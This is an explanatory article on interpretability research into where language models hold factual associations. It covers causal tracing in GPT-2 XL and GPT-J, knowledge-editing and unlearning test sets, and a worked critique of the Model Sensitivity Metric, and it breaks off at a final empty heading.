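# Which token positions hold factual associations in language models, as shown by perturbation sensitivity

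## What it means for a token position to hold a fact

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Many predictions require knowledge about the world, and models trained on enough text have a good deal of it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The prompt doesn't name the city, so the model learned the association in training and stored it somewhere in its parameters.

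Researchers often look for the fact by perturbation, which means altering one piece of the prompt, or one piece of the model's computation on it, and measuring how much the probability of "Seattle" changes. They can then compare the effects at different positions in the prompt. Altering the name "The Space Needle" usually changes the probability far more than altering "the", and the effect is often especially large at the final piece of the name. Whether that position holds the fact depends on what "holds" means, and the way a model processes text rules out the most literal reading.

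### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-J splits the prompt into nine tokens, at positions 1 to 9: "The", "Space", "Need", "le", "is", "in", "the", "city", "of". The model replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of numbers learned in training, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector at every position, called the hidden state for that position and layer. GPT-J has 28 layers, so this prompt produces 9 × 28 = 252 hidden states. The model turns only one of them into a prediction, the one at "of" after the last layer, so information at other positions can affect the prediction only if it reaches that position.

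GPT-J is a transformer, the design that nearly all current language models share. A transformer layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, describe the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$, here called $x_{i,l}$, as the previous layer's hidden state at that position plus two terms, one from attention and one from the MLP:

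$$x_{i,l} = x_{i,l-1} + a_{i,l} + m_{i,l}$$

The attention term is a weighted mixture of information from position $i$ and the positions before it:

$$a_{i,l} = \mathrm{Att}_l(x_{1,l-1}, \ldots, x_{i,l-1})$$

The MLP term uses only what is already at position $i$:

$$m_{i,l} = D_l\, f\big(U_l\, n(x_{i,l-1} + a_{i,l})\big)$$

The MLP rescales the vector ($n$), multiplies it by a matrix $U_l$ that expands it to more dimensions, applies a simple nonlinear function ($f$), and multiplies by a second matrix $D_l$ that returns it to its original number of dimensions. (GPT-J runs attention and the MLP in parallel, which makes no difference to what follows.) The layer adds both terms to the previous hidden state instead of replacing it, so information can persist from layer to layer. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals,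 attention mostly routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts.

*Sightline* (2026) points out that attention is the only operation in a standard transformer that moves information between positions. Hybrid models are the exception, since they replace some attention layers with state-space layers that also move information between positions.

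In these models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, which limits what it can contain. At "Space", the model has processed only "The Space", which could also be the start of "The Space Shuttle". The whole name is first available at the token "le". The hidden states there do not depend on later words, so they would be the same if the sentence went on to ask for the year the tower opened. They cannot contain an answer to the question about the city, because the model has not processed that question yet. At most, they contain information about the Space Needle, including its location in Seattle.

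### Why no position can store a fact

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, here (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). The prompt gives the subject and relation but leaves out the object. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) similarly uses questions that name a country and ask for its continent, so that the answer has to come from an association the model has stored.

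Hidden states last only for the computation on one prompt, while the weights (the numbers in matrices such as $U_l$ and $D_l$) stay fixed after training. A fact that remains available across prompts must therefore be stored in the weights.

The most influential account places factual associations in the MLP weights. According to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), an MLP layer, also called a feed-forward layer, has almost the same mathematical form as a memory that looks up values by keys. The first matrix contains the keys, each of which responds to some pattern in the input. The second matrix contains one value for each key, and the layer outputs the sum of these values, each weighted by how strongly its key responded. On this view, the number of memories in a layer is the length of the expanded vector between the two matrices, which was 2,048 in the original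 transformer. Meng and colleagues also describe the layer as performing a lookup, but they treat the second matrix as a single associative memory rather than assigning a separate memory to each neuron.

In the equations, the position index $i$ appears on every vector but on neither of the two matrices. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, states that the MLP transformations are the same across positions and differ only from layer to layer. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) gives the example of a sequence of 11 tokens, which takes 11 passes through the same weights. For the Space Needle prompt, each of GPT-J's 28 MLPs runs nine times, using the same matrices for "le" as for "The" and "of". Putting a ten-token sentence in front of the prompt moves "le" from position 4 to position 14, where the same matrices process it.

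Mixture-of-experts models replace the MLP in a layer with several subnetworks, and a router picks among them for each token, so "le" and "of" may pass through different weights. Even so, no subnetwork is tied to a position, because the router could send any token to any of them.

The lookup picture plausibly explains why one position matters so much more than its neighbours. A key for the Space Needle responds only when its input represents the Space Needle, which first happens at "le". The MLP then adds the associated value to the hidden state at that position. At "The", the same key receives a different vector and its response stays near zero. The fact itself is stored in the weights, so a position can only be a place where the model reads the fact or where hidden states carry the result towards the end of the prompt.

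Meng and colleagues hypothesize that factual associations are located in MLP modules, at certain middle layers, when the model processes the subject's last token. This hypothesis combines the two kinds of location, because the modules and layers specify which weights hold the association, and the last subject token specifies the position at which those weights retrieve it.

### Four different questions

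"Where is the fact?" can ask for any of the following, and each calls for a different experiment.

- Which input tokens does the answer depend on? Researchers replace tokens, add noise to their embeddings, or score them by a gradient, as the Model Sensitivity Metric does.
- At which position and layer do hidden states carry the information? This is the target of causal tracing, which corrupts the subject and then restores clean hidden states to see which ones bring "Seattle" back.
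- Which weights store the association? An answer requires some intervention on the weights, or on the components they make up.
- Which tokens of the answer express it? In a one-word completion this is trivial. In a long answer it is not.

The fact that a model needs a token to answer correctly doesn't show where it stores the association. When Hase and colleagues added random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", the probability of "Seattle" fell from 0.923 to 0.001. Suppose one model stores this association in the MLP of layer 6, while another spreads it over ten later layers or keeps it in its attention weights. Noise on the name would ruin the answer in both, because the rest of the prompt doesn't identify what to locate, and either model could answer "Seattle" only by luck. Since the probability would collapse wherever the association was stored, the collapse isn't evidence for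 any particular location. It would occur even in a model that stored nothing about the Space Needle and copied "Seattle" from an encyclopedia entry earlier in the prompt.

A more recent experiment also suggests that dependence and storage are different. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports a search for single MLP neurons that respond consistently to one entity across varied prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, for most of the entities tested, activating the entity's neuron was enough to recover correct knowledge about it, even when the context did not mention it. The name normally selects the fact, but apparently something else can too. Suppressing a neuron also erased recall for its own entity and left recall for others intact. The causal results varied across model families, so models in general may not organise what they know this way.

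Knowing where hidden states carry a fact does not show where the model stores it either. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested which layers have to process the subject's name at the name's own token positions. For a prompt about Angela Merkel's mother tongue, they let only a few chosen layers process her representation and filled in the skipped layers with hidden states from the same prompt about Bill Gates. They then searched for a set of layers that still gave "German" and in which every layer was necessary. In LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, these sets mostly contained several layers with gaps between them, and for most facts a second, deeper set also worked at the same positions. Hochman and colleagues conclude that the model stores the fact across the parameters of several layers.

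That finding seems to conflict with the finding that removing certain single neurons erases everything the model can recall about an entity. The two may be compatible, since a neuron that identifies the entity could feed several later layers that supply the entity's attributes, but this is a guess.

An edit at one location in a model can produce the desired behaviour, but this is weaker evidence than it looks that the relevant weights are there. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness rather than single facts. An earlier method had picked out 16 of the 1,024 attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention) in Alpaca-7B as the site of truthful behaviour. Optimised edits at those heads made the model about as truthful as training the whole model did, but optimised edits at 16 random heads often worked just as well. *LMs as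 Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which the selected parameters should be necessary for a given fact in a given task, sufficient for it, and specific to it, so that intervening on them leaves other facts unchanged.

The question about answer tokens comes up mainly when researchers try to remove facts from a model. Suppose a model answers "The Space Needle is a well-known tower in the city of Seattle." Only the last word expresses the location, and most of the others would appear in a sentence about any tower. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, note that texts chosen for removal typically contain many tokens irrelevant to the target knowledge, and that simple methods that lower the probability of every token often damage the model's general ability. Some later methods therefore select or weight the tokens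 that matter. These are tokens the model is supposed to produce, so identifying them doesn't show which prompt tokens the answer depends on.

### Editing, unlearning and the test sets

Knowledge editing is one practical use of claims about where a model holds facts. It changes a model so that it gives a new object for a chosen subject and relation. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) adds that this should not require retraining the entire model. Meng and colleagues use the example of moving the Space Needle to Paris. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists the three properties that researchers have traditionally checked. Reliability means that the original prompt now yields "Paris". Generalisation means that a reworded prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", also yields "Paris". Locality means that unrelated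 predictions stay the same, so the model still places Pike Place Market in Seattle.

Unlearning aims for a model that behaves as if it had never learned certain data, rather than one that gives a particular replacement answer. The training data is divided into a forget set, which the model should lose, and a retain set, which it should keep. The unlearned model is judged against a retain model, which is trained only on the retain set. A model that had never seen the Space Needle mentioned would still name some city when asked where it is, and might occasionally guess Seattle, so the unlearned model doesn't have to avoid that answer entirely. For large models the comparison is mostly hypothetical because, as Qiu and colleagues observe, retraining from scratch without the forget set is generally infeasible.

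CounterFact and ZsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) are two of the four test sets that recur in this research. CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues compiled, has 21,919 records. Each gives a false object for a real fact, along with paraphrases to test generalisation and prompts about neighbouring subjects to test locality. ZsRE is an easier editing test. Meng and colleagues used a slice of 10,000 records, each with a factual statement, a paraphrase and one unrelated fact.

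*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset of 200 fictitious authors with 20 question-answer pairs each, and a model has to forget 2, 10 or 20 of these authors. Because the authors do not exist, a model can learn about them only from this dataset, and it takes little compute to train a retain model that has never seen the authors to be forgotten. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write the questions and told it to put the author's full name in each one, so answers should depend heavily on the name's tokens.

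The Harry Potter questions test whether a model has lost its knowledge of J. K. Rowling's novels. Eldan and Russinovich tried to remove this knowledge from a model in 2023. The material is real and appears throughout the training data, and Maini and colleagues doubt that it is clear what forgetting such a famous subject would mean.

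## Causal tracing by corrupting the subject and restoring hidden states

Causal tracing is a method for finding the hidden states that carry a fact towards the answer. It corrupts the subject's name, then restores one original hidden state at a time. Meng and colleagues introduced it in 2022 and tested it mainly on GPT-2 XL, an open model from 2019 with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters.

Causal tracing is easiest to follow with two names instead of one corrupted name. GPT-2 XL completes a sentence about Shaquille O'Neal's sport with "basketball". In *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, an early version of the same paper, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) copied hidden states one at a time from a sentence about the soccer player Megan Rapinoe into the model's computation on the O'Neal sentence. Copying a single vector could change "basketball" to "soccer". The strong effects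 fell into two regions, now known as the early site, at the last token of the name in early to middle layers, and the late site, at the end of the prompt in later layers.

### Three runs of the model

The usual form of the procedure needs only one subject, because random noise takes the place of the second one. For the Space Needle prompt in GPT-J, it works like this:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt. The researchers save the hidden state $x_{i,l}$ for every position $i$ and layer $l$. They also record $P(o)$, the probability of the correct object $o$, which here is "Seattle".
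2. In the corrupted run, they add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the four subject tokens, so position $i$ starts from $x^*_{i,0} = x_{i,0} + \varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is a vector of random numbers. The other five embeddings stay as they were. The model computes every layer from these inputs and gives "Seattle" a lower probability, $P^*(o)$.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but overwrite one hidden state with its clean value, setting $x^*_{i,l} := x_{i,l}$ at a single position and layer. The model computes everything after that point as usual, which gives a third probability, $P^*_{i,l}(o)$.

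The noise has to be strong enough to ruin the answer, and Meng and colleagues eventually settled on a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. They compare the runs using two differences, the total effect (TE) and the indirect effect (IE):

$$\mathrm{TE} = P(o) - P^*(o)$$

$$\mathrm{IE}_{i,l} = P^*_{i,l}(o) - P^*(o)$$

The total effect is how much the noise lowers the probability of the correct answer. The indirect effect is how much restoring one clean hidden state raises that probability again. Both terms come from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, in this case the hidden state.

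A full trace of this prompt takes 252 restored runs for each sample of noise, one for each hidden state. Researchers usually draw the results as a heatmap, with positions on one axis and layers on the other. Averaging over many prompts gives the average total effect (ATE) and, for each cell of the heatmap, the average indirect effect (AIE). Before averaging, researchers group positions by role, such as last subject token or last prompt token, because prompts differ in length and position 4 in one prompt has little in common with position 4 in another.

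The transformer architecture determines the values of some cells. Restoring the final hidden state at "of" always recovers the whole total effect, because the model computes its prediction from that vector alone. Restoring a final-layer hidden state at any other position does nothing, since no later layer uses it. Restoring the embedding of "is" also does nothing, because no noise was added to it. Strong effects at the end of the prompt in the last few layers are therefore unsurprising, as Meng and colleagues point out.

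The early site is more informative because the experiment's design doesn't guarantee that it will appear. When the researchers restore one hidden state at "le", the hidden states at "The", "Space" and "Need" remain corrupted, and later layers still use them. If the model predicts "Seattle" again anyway, the restored vector must have contained much of the information the model needed from the name.

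The indirect effects of different cells in the heatmap don't add up to the total effect. Information persists from layer to layer, so the hidden state at the token "le" after layer 10 contains most of what was there after layer 9. Restoring either state brings back much of the same information, and a sum over the heatmap would count that information many times.

### A worked example

For the Space Needle prompt, the two probabilities that Hase and colleagues measured in GPT-J give a total effect of

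$$\mathrm{TE} = 0.923 - 0.001 = 0.922$$

Suppose that restoring a clean hidden state at "le" raised the probability to 0.601. This third number is invented for illustration. The indirect effect would be

$$\mathrm{IE} = 0.601 - 0.001 = 0.600$$

and the restored state would have recovered 0.600 / 0.922, or about 65%, of what the noise took away.

That fraction is often more useful than the raw difference. In another invented case, noise lowers the probability of a correct answer from 0.30 to 0.10 and a restored state raises it to 0.23. The recovered fraction is again 65%, but the indirect effect is only 0.13, so this fact would count for less than a quarter as much as the Space Needle fact in an average of raw differences. Hase and colleagues use the fraction for this reason, with 0 meaning no effect and 1 meaning full recovery. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park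 and Jo, 2026) also uses it, because the size of the gap varies widely between models. The GPT-2 XL averages from 2022 are raw differences, so the facts to which the model assigns the highest probability influence them most.

For the published Space Needle heatmap, Hase and colleagues restored the MLP outputs (the terms $m_{i,l}$) of ten neighbouring layers at once, whereas the basic procedure restores whole hidden states.

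### The average over 1,000 facts

A single heatmap might not be typical, so Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. They gave the model openings built from CounterFact's facts and templates and let it continue with the most probable token at each step. They kept a text if the model named the correct object before any other capitalised word, and used everything before the object as the prompt. The results therefore cover facts the model can already recall. They ran each prompt with ten different samples of noise.

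In the clean runs, the correct object had an average probability of 27.0%. Adding noise to the subject reduced this to 8.47%, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. The probability probably doesn't fall to zero because the rest of the prompt still narrows down the answer. For example, only a few sports are likely to follow "plays the sport of", even when noise obscures the athlete's name.

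Restoring one hidden state at the last subject token had its largest average effect at layer 15, where it brought back 8.7 points, or almost half of the total effect. (Meng and colleagues number the layers from 0, so the last one is layer 47.) Their appendix gives a lower figure for what seems to be the same measurement, with an average probability of 15.0% after restoration, a gain of only 6.5 points. On either figure, restoring one vector out of several hundred recovers at least a third of what the noise removed.

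The best layer varies from fact to fact. When Meng and colleagues picked the most effective hidden state at the last subject token separately for each text, the average probability rose to 19.5%. Some of that increase is probably chance, since the highest of 48 noisy measurements tends to overstate the true effect. But they plotted the averages with 95% confidence intervals, and the peaks at both the early and the late site were clearly higher than the surrounding values.

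### Separating the MLPs from attention

A hidden state is a sum of many contributions, so a large effect at the last subject token doesn't show which part of the model produced it. To find out, Meng and colleagues restored only the MLP terms $m_{i,l}$ or only the attention terms $a_{i,l}$ and left the rest of the computation corrupted.

Restoring the MLP or attention output of a single layer generally had almost no effect. They took this to mean that the decisive information builds up over several layers, so they restored ten layers at a time. The largest average effects in GPT-2 XL are listed below, with the attention effect at the last subject token for comparison.

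| Restored part | Position | Layer (or centre of the ten) | Average indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last subject token | 15 | 8.7 points |
| Ten MLP outputs | Last subject token | 17 | 6.6 points |
| Ten attention outputs | Last subject token | – | 1.6 points |
| Ten attention outputs | Last prompt token | 32 | 8.0 points |

At the last subject token, the MLPs had about four times the effect of attention. At the last prompt token, attention had the larger effect, which makes sense because only attention can bring information there from the subject.

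The MLP effect could be much larger for individual facts. Meng and colleagues could usually find ten consecutive MLP outputs that almost restored the original probability. The best set for each text gave an average probability of 23.6%, compared with 27.0% in the clean runs. Again, choosing the best result for each text inflates the average somewhat.

### Freezing the MLPs

These effects do not show what the hidden states at the last subject token contain. A state in a low layer might already contain the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Or it might only identify the Space Needle, and restoring it brings back the prediction "Seattle" because later MLPs use that identity to look up the city. The basic trace gives the same result in both cases.

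Meng and colleagues separated the two with an extra intervention. They restored a hidden state at the last subject token as before, but held every MLP output at that position to its value from the corrupted run. If $\tilde m_{i,k}$ is the corrupted MLP output at layer $k$, then the hidden states above the restored layer follow

$$x^*_{i,k} = x^*_{i,k-1} + a^*_{i,k} + \tilde m_{i,k}$$

The restored vector can still affect the answer, because it remains part of the sum and attention at later positions can read it, but it can no longer change what the MLPs at its own position add. Freezing these MLPs should make little difference if the vector already contains the city, but should remove most of the vector's effect if it only identifies the tower.

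Freezing the MLPs removed the effect of the hidden states in the lowest layers but left most of it intact in higher layers. Somewhere between these layers, the MLPs must have turned a representation of the subject into something closer to the answer. Meng and colleagues put this change at around layer 18, the layer that ROME, their method for editing facts, modifies in GPT-2 XL.

This is better evidence for a lookup in the MLPs than the heatmap alone, because it tests the route by which a hidden state affects the answer. Meng and colleagues proposed that the lookup's results accumulate at the last subject token, and that attention in higher layers then copies them to the end of the prompt.

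They also made the stronger claim that any fact could be stored equally well in any one of the middle MLPs. They based this on an earlier finding that swapping a transformer's layers changes its behaviour very little. Hase and colleagues point to evidence that arbitrary swaps do great damage, and say it would be surprising if the layer made no difference. The two findings may be compatible, since the earlier experiment swapped adjacent layers. The freezing test can't resolve this because it freezes all the MLPs at one position together. It shows that they matter jointly, but it would give much the same result whether one layer stored the fact or six shared it.

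### The same test on GPT-J

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment on GPT-J with 501 facts that the model predicted correctly, again using ten noise samples per fact. The overall pattern was the same as in GPT-2 XL, with strong MLP effects at the last subject token and strong attention effects at the last prompt token.

The one clear difference was that restoring attention in the earliest layers at the last subject token also had a strong effect in GPT-J, but not in GPT-2 XL. If attention has as much effect as the MLPs at that position, the association may be partly in the attention weights.

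The freezing test suggested otherwise. Freezing the attention outputs at the last subject token in their corrupted state hardly changed the effects of restored hidden states, but freezing the MLP outputs reduced those effects sharply, and this reduction became smaller only after layer 8. The researchers concluded that the MLPs that matter most for recall in GPT-J are in layers 3 to 8, and that early attention gathers the pieces of the name into one representation. At "le", for example, attention has to bring in "The", "Space" and "Need" before an MLP can respond to the whole name.

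This explanation fits both results. Restoring early attention helps because it delivers an intact name to the last subject token. Once a restored hidden state contains the name, attention no longer has to deliver it, so freezing attention does little harm.

It is less clear why GPT-J differs from GPT-2 XL. The first paper reported a similar effect in GPT-J and suggested that a model with 28 layers has to assemble the name in one or two of them, while a model with 48 can spread this over more layers. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found evidence against this. They saw no clear early attention effect in GPT-2 Small (12 layers) or GPT-2 Medium (24 layers) but did see one in GPT-2 Large (36 layers), so the number of layers can't be the whole explanation.

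Choe and colleagues also doubt that freezing is a fair test of attention. An MLP works on each position separately, so freezing it cuts off its contribution directly. But attention can carry the same information along several routes, so blocking one may leave the others open. If Choe and colleagues are right, the small effect of freezing attention in GPT-J is weaker evidence than the large effect of freezing the MLPs.

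GPT-J's averages show where the effect tends to be strongest, but facts also vary a good deal, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular one. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in the model and found that many had their strongest MLP effects outside layers 4 to 9, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. (They count layers from 1, so their layers 4 to 9 are layers 3 to 8 in the mass-editing paper.)

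These results all date from 2022 and 2023 and come from models that are now old and small. Park and Jo (2026) have since found both sites in newer models, including Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Choe and colleagues found unusually strong early attention effects in Qwen-based models.

### When the last token does not decide

Even in GPT-2 XL, the last subject token isn't always the important one. The appendix to the first paper includes several names that are exceptions.

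For some subjects, the first word matters more than the last. When the model predicts that Microsoft makes "Windows Media Player", the decisive MLP effects are at "Windows", and the last word matters little. For "Mitsubishi Electric", whose headquarters are in Tokyo, restoring hidden states at "Mitsubishi" recovers the correct answer, while restoring them at "Electric" has little effect.

The third is Madame de Montesson, an eighteenth-century French noblewoman. In a prompt about where she died, the decisive word is "Madame", the first word of her name. It seems unlikely that GPT-2 XL retrieves facts about her at that word, because the rest of her name comes later. A simpler explanation is that a French title makes a French city a good guess. If so, the model got the answer right without using any information specific to her, and the trace correctly located the word that led to the guess.

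These exceptions suggest a more general rule, that the decisive position is the first one at which the model has processed enough of the name to produce the answer. For "The Space Needle" that is the last token. For "Mitsubishi Electric" it is much earlier, because "Mitsubishi" alone suggests Tokyo. The rule would also explain why "NTFS", another Microsoft product, follows the usual pattern. The name is an acronym, and the strong effect comes at its final letter, when the model has processed all of it.

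The last subject token doesn't always have a decisive effect. In one prompt about a musician's instrument, no part of the subject's name had a decisive MLP effect, and the model seemed to guess "piano" mainly from the word "performing". In another case, the last subject token had only a weak effect, and no other token in the name had a strong one. Meng and colleagues present these as individual examples, and an average over 1,000 facts doesn't show how common such cases are.

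### Checking for an edge effect

The early site appears at the last subject token, which is also the last token to receive noise in the standard procedure. This position might therefore look important because it lies at the boundary between corrupted and clean embeddings, rather than because the model has just finished processing the name.

Meng and colleagues tested this by adding noise to one more token after the subject, which would be "is" in the Space Needle prompt. This moved the edge of the noise one position to the right, but the strong MLP effects stayed at the last subject token, so an edge effect is an unlikely explanation. The test doesn't rule out other distortions from the noise, since both versions of the experiment corrupt the subject in the same way.

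Meng and colleagues also applied integrated gradients to the same example prompts that they had traced. This method estimates how sensitive the output is to small changes in each hidden state and adds up the estimates over a series of steps. The resulting heatmaps were scattered and did not show the early site, singling out neither the last subject token nor the middle-layer MLPs.

One possible reason is that a gradient measures the effect of a slight change to a vector, while causal tracing replaces the whole vector. But gradients don't always miss the early site. Park and Jo multiplied each activation by its gradient, and this simpler score picked out the same positions and layers as causal tracing in the models they studied.

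## Scoring each input token by how strongly a perturbation changes the answer

Causal tracing is slow because it runs the model separately for each hidden state it restores. Gradients need much less computation, since one forward and one backward pass give a sensitivity score for every token.

In *Erasing Without Remembering*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025) propose a score of this kind, the Model Sensitivity Metric (MSM), to decide which tokens to perturb in PERMU, their method for making a model forget facts. They found that MSM was higher on average for words in the subject's name than for other words.

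### From a gradient to a score

The metric starts from a loss, a number that rises as the model's output gets worse. The usual loss for a factual prompt is $-\log P(o)$, where $P(o)$ is the probability of the correct object. Each token's embedding is a vector of $n$ numbers, and the gradient $g_i$ lists how steeply the loss changes with each number in the embedding of token $i$. If a small perturbation $\delta$ moves that embedding, the loss changes by approximately

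$$g_i \cdot \delta = \sum_{k=1}^{n} g_{i,k}\,\delta_k$$

Wang and colleagues don't use the length of the gradient directly. They build an $n \times n$ matrix from it and define the MSM as the matrix's largest eigenvalue. With the gradient written as a column, the matrix is

$$H_i = g_i\, g_i^{\top}$$

An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector without turning it off its line. Finding the largest one usually takes some computation, but here the answer follows from the way $H_i$ acts on any vector $v$:

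$$H_i v = g_i\,(g_i \cdot v)$$

The result is always a multiple of $g_i$, which means that the matrix has rank one. If $v$ is at right angles to $g_i$, the result is zero, so all those directions have eigenvalue 0. If $v$ is $g_i$ itself, the result is $g_i$ multiplied by $g_i \cdot g_i$. The largest eigenvalue is therefore the squared length of the gradient:

$$\mathrm{MSM}_i = \|g_i\|^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{n} g_{i,k}^2$$

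For a two-number embedding with gradient (3, 4), the matrix has rows (9, 12) and (12, 16), and its eigenvalues are 25 and 0. The larger eigenvalue equals the sum of the squared gradient entries, 3² + 4² = 25. For an embedding of 2,048 numbers, using this sum avoids computing a matrix with over 4 million entries.

The matrix comes from earlier work on adversarial attacks, small changes to an input that make a model give a wrong answer. That work used the Fisher information matrix, which sums one rank-one matrix for each possible answer, weighted by that answer's probability. The sum generally has a higher rank, so its largest eigenvalue isn't just the squared length of a single vector. The conference version of the paper, *Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2026), explains that $H_i$ is the special case in which the correct answer has weight 1 and every other answer has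 weight 0.

The metric also depends on $P(o)$, the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. If the loss is $-\log P(o)$, its slope with respect to the answer's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) is $-(1 - P(o))$, which approaches zero as $P(o)$ approaches 1. Suppose the name affects the logit equally strongly in two prompts, but $P(o)$ is 0.5 in the first and 0.9 in the second. The squared slopes are 0.25 and 0.01, so the name scores 25 times as high in the first prompt.

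An average of MSM values over many prompts can therefore depend mostly on the facts the model knows least well. Averages of raw indirect effects in causal tracing tend to have the opposite bias.

### The claimed link between score and loss

Wang and colleagues state in a proposition that, for a fixed perturbation, the loss is proportional to the MSM. This is a stronger claim than that the gradient measures sensitivity. They assert the proportionality in the 2025 version and give a proof in the appendix to the 2026 version.

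The proof replaces the language model with a single matrix $W$ and measures the loss as the squared distance between the outputs for the original embedding $x$ and the perturbed embedding $\hat{x}$. With $\delta = \hat{x} - x$, this is

$$J = \|W x - W \hat{x}\|^2 = \|W\delta\|^2$$

Differentiating with respect to $x$ gives $-2\,W^{\top}W\delta$, and the squared length of that gradient is the score:

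$$\mathrm{MSM} = 4\,\|W^{\top}W\delta\|^2$$

The loss applies $W$ to the perturbation once, while the score applies $W$ and then $W^{\top}$, so directions that $W$ amplifies count for more in the score than in the loss. The examples in the table below show that the two aren't proportional. The matrix diag(2, 1) doubles the first number in a vector and leaves the second unchanged, and all four perturbations have length 0.1.

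| $W$ | Perturbation | Loss | MSM | MSM divided by loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(2, 1) | (0.1, 0) | 0.04 | 0.64 | 16 |
| diag(2, 1) | (0, 0.1) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 4 |
| diag(3, 2, 1) | (0, 0.1, 0) | 0.04 | 0.64 | 16 |
| diag(3, 2, 1) | (0.06, 0, 0.08) | 0.0388 | 1.192 | about 31 |

If the loss were proportional to the score, the last column would be constant for each matrix. With diag(2, 1), one perturbation produces four times the loss of the other but sixteen times the score. With diag(3, 2, 1), the score even ranks the perturbations in the wrong order, because the one with the slightly smaller loss has nearly double the score.

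The exact formula in the proof gives the same values. For diag(2, 1), the score is 20 times the loss minus a term that depends on the perturbation. That term is 0.16 for both perturbations, so the scores are 0.80 − 0.16 = 0.64 and 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04. Subtracting it breaks the proportionality between score and loss.

Wang and colleagues then replace the subtracted terms with a simpler expression, which turns the equation into an upper bound on the score. This bound only limits how high the score can be for a given loss, so a token could produce a large loss and still have a low score. The bound also contains a term multiplied by $n - 3$, and since $n$ is in the thousands for most language models, the bound may be too loose to be very useful.

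"For a fixed perturbation" could also mean that the perturbation has the same direction and length for every token. In that case the proposition doesn't distinguish between tokens, because the loss depends only on the difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, not on the original embedding. For example, when $W$ is diag(2, 1), adding (0.1, 0) to the embedding of any token, whether "the" or "Space", gives a loss of 0.04 and a score of 0.64.

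Any difference between tokens must therefore come from the nonlinear parts of a real network, which the proof leaves out. Attention and the MLPs make the effect of a small change depend on the token and its context. For small perturbations, one could approximate this by giving each position its own matrix $W_i$. If one position's matrix is twice that of an otherwise identical position, the same perturbation produces four times the loss and sixteen times the score, so even in this favourable case the score grows with the square of the loss.

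The metric doesn't need the proposition, though. Suppose $\delta$ is random noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ in every dimension, and the loss is an ordinary one such as $-\log P(o)$. The linear approximation above then gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g_i \cdot \delta)^2\big] = \sigma^2\,\|g_i\|^2 = \sigma^2\,\mathrm{MSM}_i$$

So the MSM is proportional to the expected squared change in the loss under weak random noise. This seems to me a sounder reason to use it than the published proof.

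It applies only when the noise is weak, but both PERMU and causal tracing use noise strong enough to make the model stop giving the answer.

### Subject words and other words

Wang and colleagues measured the MSM on Phi-1.3B, a small open model, using questions from TOFU, the Harry Potter set and ZsRE. They compared the average MSM for subject words with that for all other words.

| Dataset | Subject words | Other words | Ratio in the paper | Ratio of the two averages |
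|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 0.000561 | 0.000219 | 2.66 | 2.56 |
| Harry Potter | 0.003219 | 0.001708 | 1.86 | 1.88 |
| ZsRE | 0.005961 | 0.003082 | 1.93 | 1.93 |

Subject words scored higher in all three datasets. The paper's ratio for TOFU doesn't match its averages, which give about 2.56, and the Harry Potter ratio is also slightly off. Rounding can't explain either discrepancy. Wang and colleagues may have computed a ratio for each question and averaged those, or they may have made a small arithmetic error. The 2026 version repeats the numbers, and the conclusion doesn't depend on them.

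The MSM squares the gradient, which exaggerates the differences. In square-root terms, the typical gradient is about 1.6 times as long for subject words as for other words in TOFU, and about 1.4 times as long in the other two datasets.

The scores also vary a great deal between datasets. Subject words in ZsRE score more than ten times as high as subject words in TOFU, and even the other words in the Harry Potter questions score about three times as high as TOFU's subject words. TOFU's low scores are more likely to come from the model being more certain of its answers, which would shrink every gradient, than from the model barely using the authors' names. Differences in answer length could also matter. The scores are only of much use for finding which words an answer depends on when they are compared within a dataset, or better still within a question.

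TOFU may have the highest ratio because often only the author's name identifies the answer. In the Harry Potter questions, other words may identify it too. For example, one question asks what is a "monstrous thing" to do according to Firenze, and the answer is to slay a unicorn. Firenze is the obvious subject, but "monstrous thing" probably helps identify the answer just as much. If those words count as "other", they raise the average for other words and lower the ratio.

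### What the averages leave out

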